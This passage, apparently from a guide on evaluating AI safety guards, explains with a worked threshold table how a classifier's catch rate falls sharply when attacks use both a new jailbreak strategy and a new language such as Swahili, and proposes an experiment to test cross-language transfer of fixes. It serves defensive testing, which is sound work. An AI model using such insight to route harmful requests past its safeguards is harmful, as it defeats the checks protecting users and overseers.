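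Testing a guard against new strategies and new languages separately may make it look safer than it is against a new strategy in a new language. In the earlier threshold example, the guard flagged prompts that scored above 2.33, and harmful English prompts scored 4 on average. If a new language lowers that average by 1 and a new strategy lowers it by 1.5, the guard performs as follows.

| Attack | Average score | Caught |
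|---|---|---|
| Familiar strategy and language | 4.0 | 95% |
| New language only | 3.0 | 75% |
| New strategy only | 2.5 | 57% |
| Both new | 1.5 | 20% |

If the two losses were independent, the guard would catch about 45% of attacks in the last row (0.95 × 0.75/0.95 × 0.57/0.95). It catches less than half that many because the first loss removes most of the margin above the threshold. Real guards may behave differently, and only testing the combination can show whether they do.

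Testing whether an English fix works in another language requires a slightly different setup. The guard should be trained on Swahili data, for example, and on English examples of the new strategy, but not on Swahili examples of it. Researchers could then add Swahili examples of the strategy to the training data and measure the improvement. A small improvement would mean that the English fix had already carried over, and a large one would mean that the developer needs to translate new attacks before each update.
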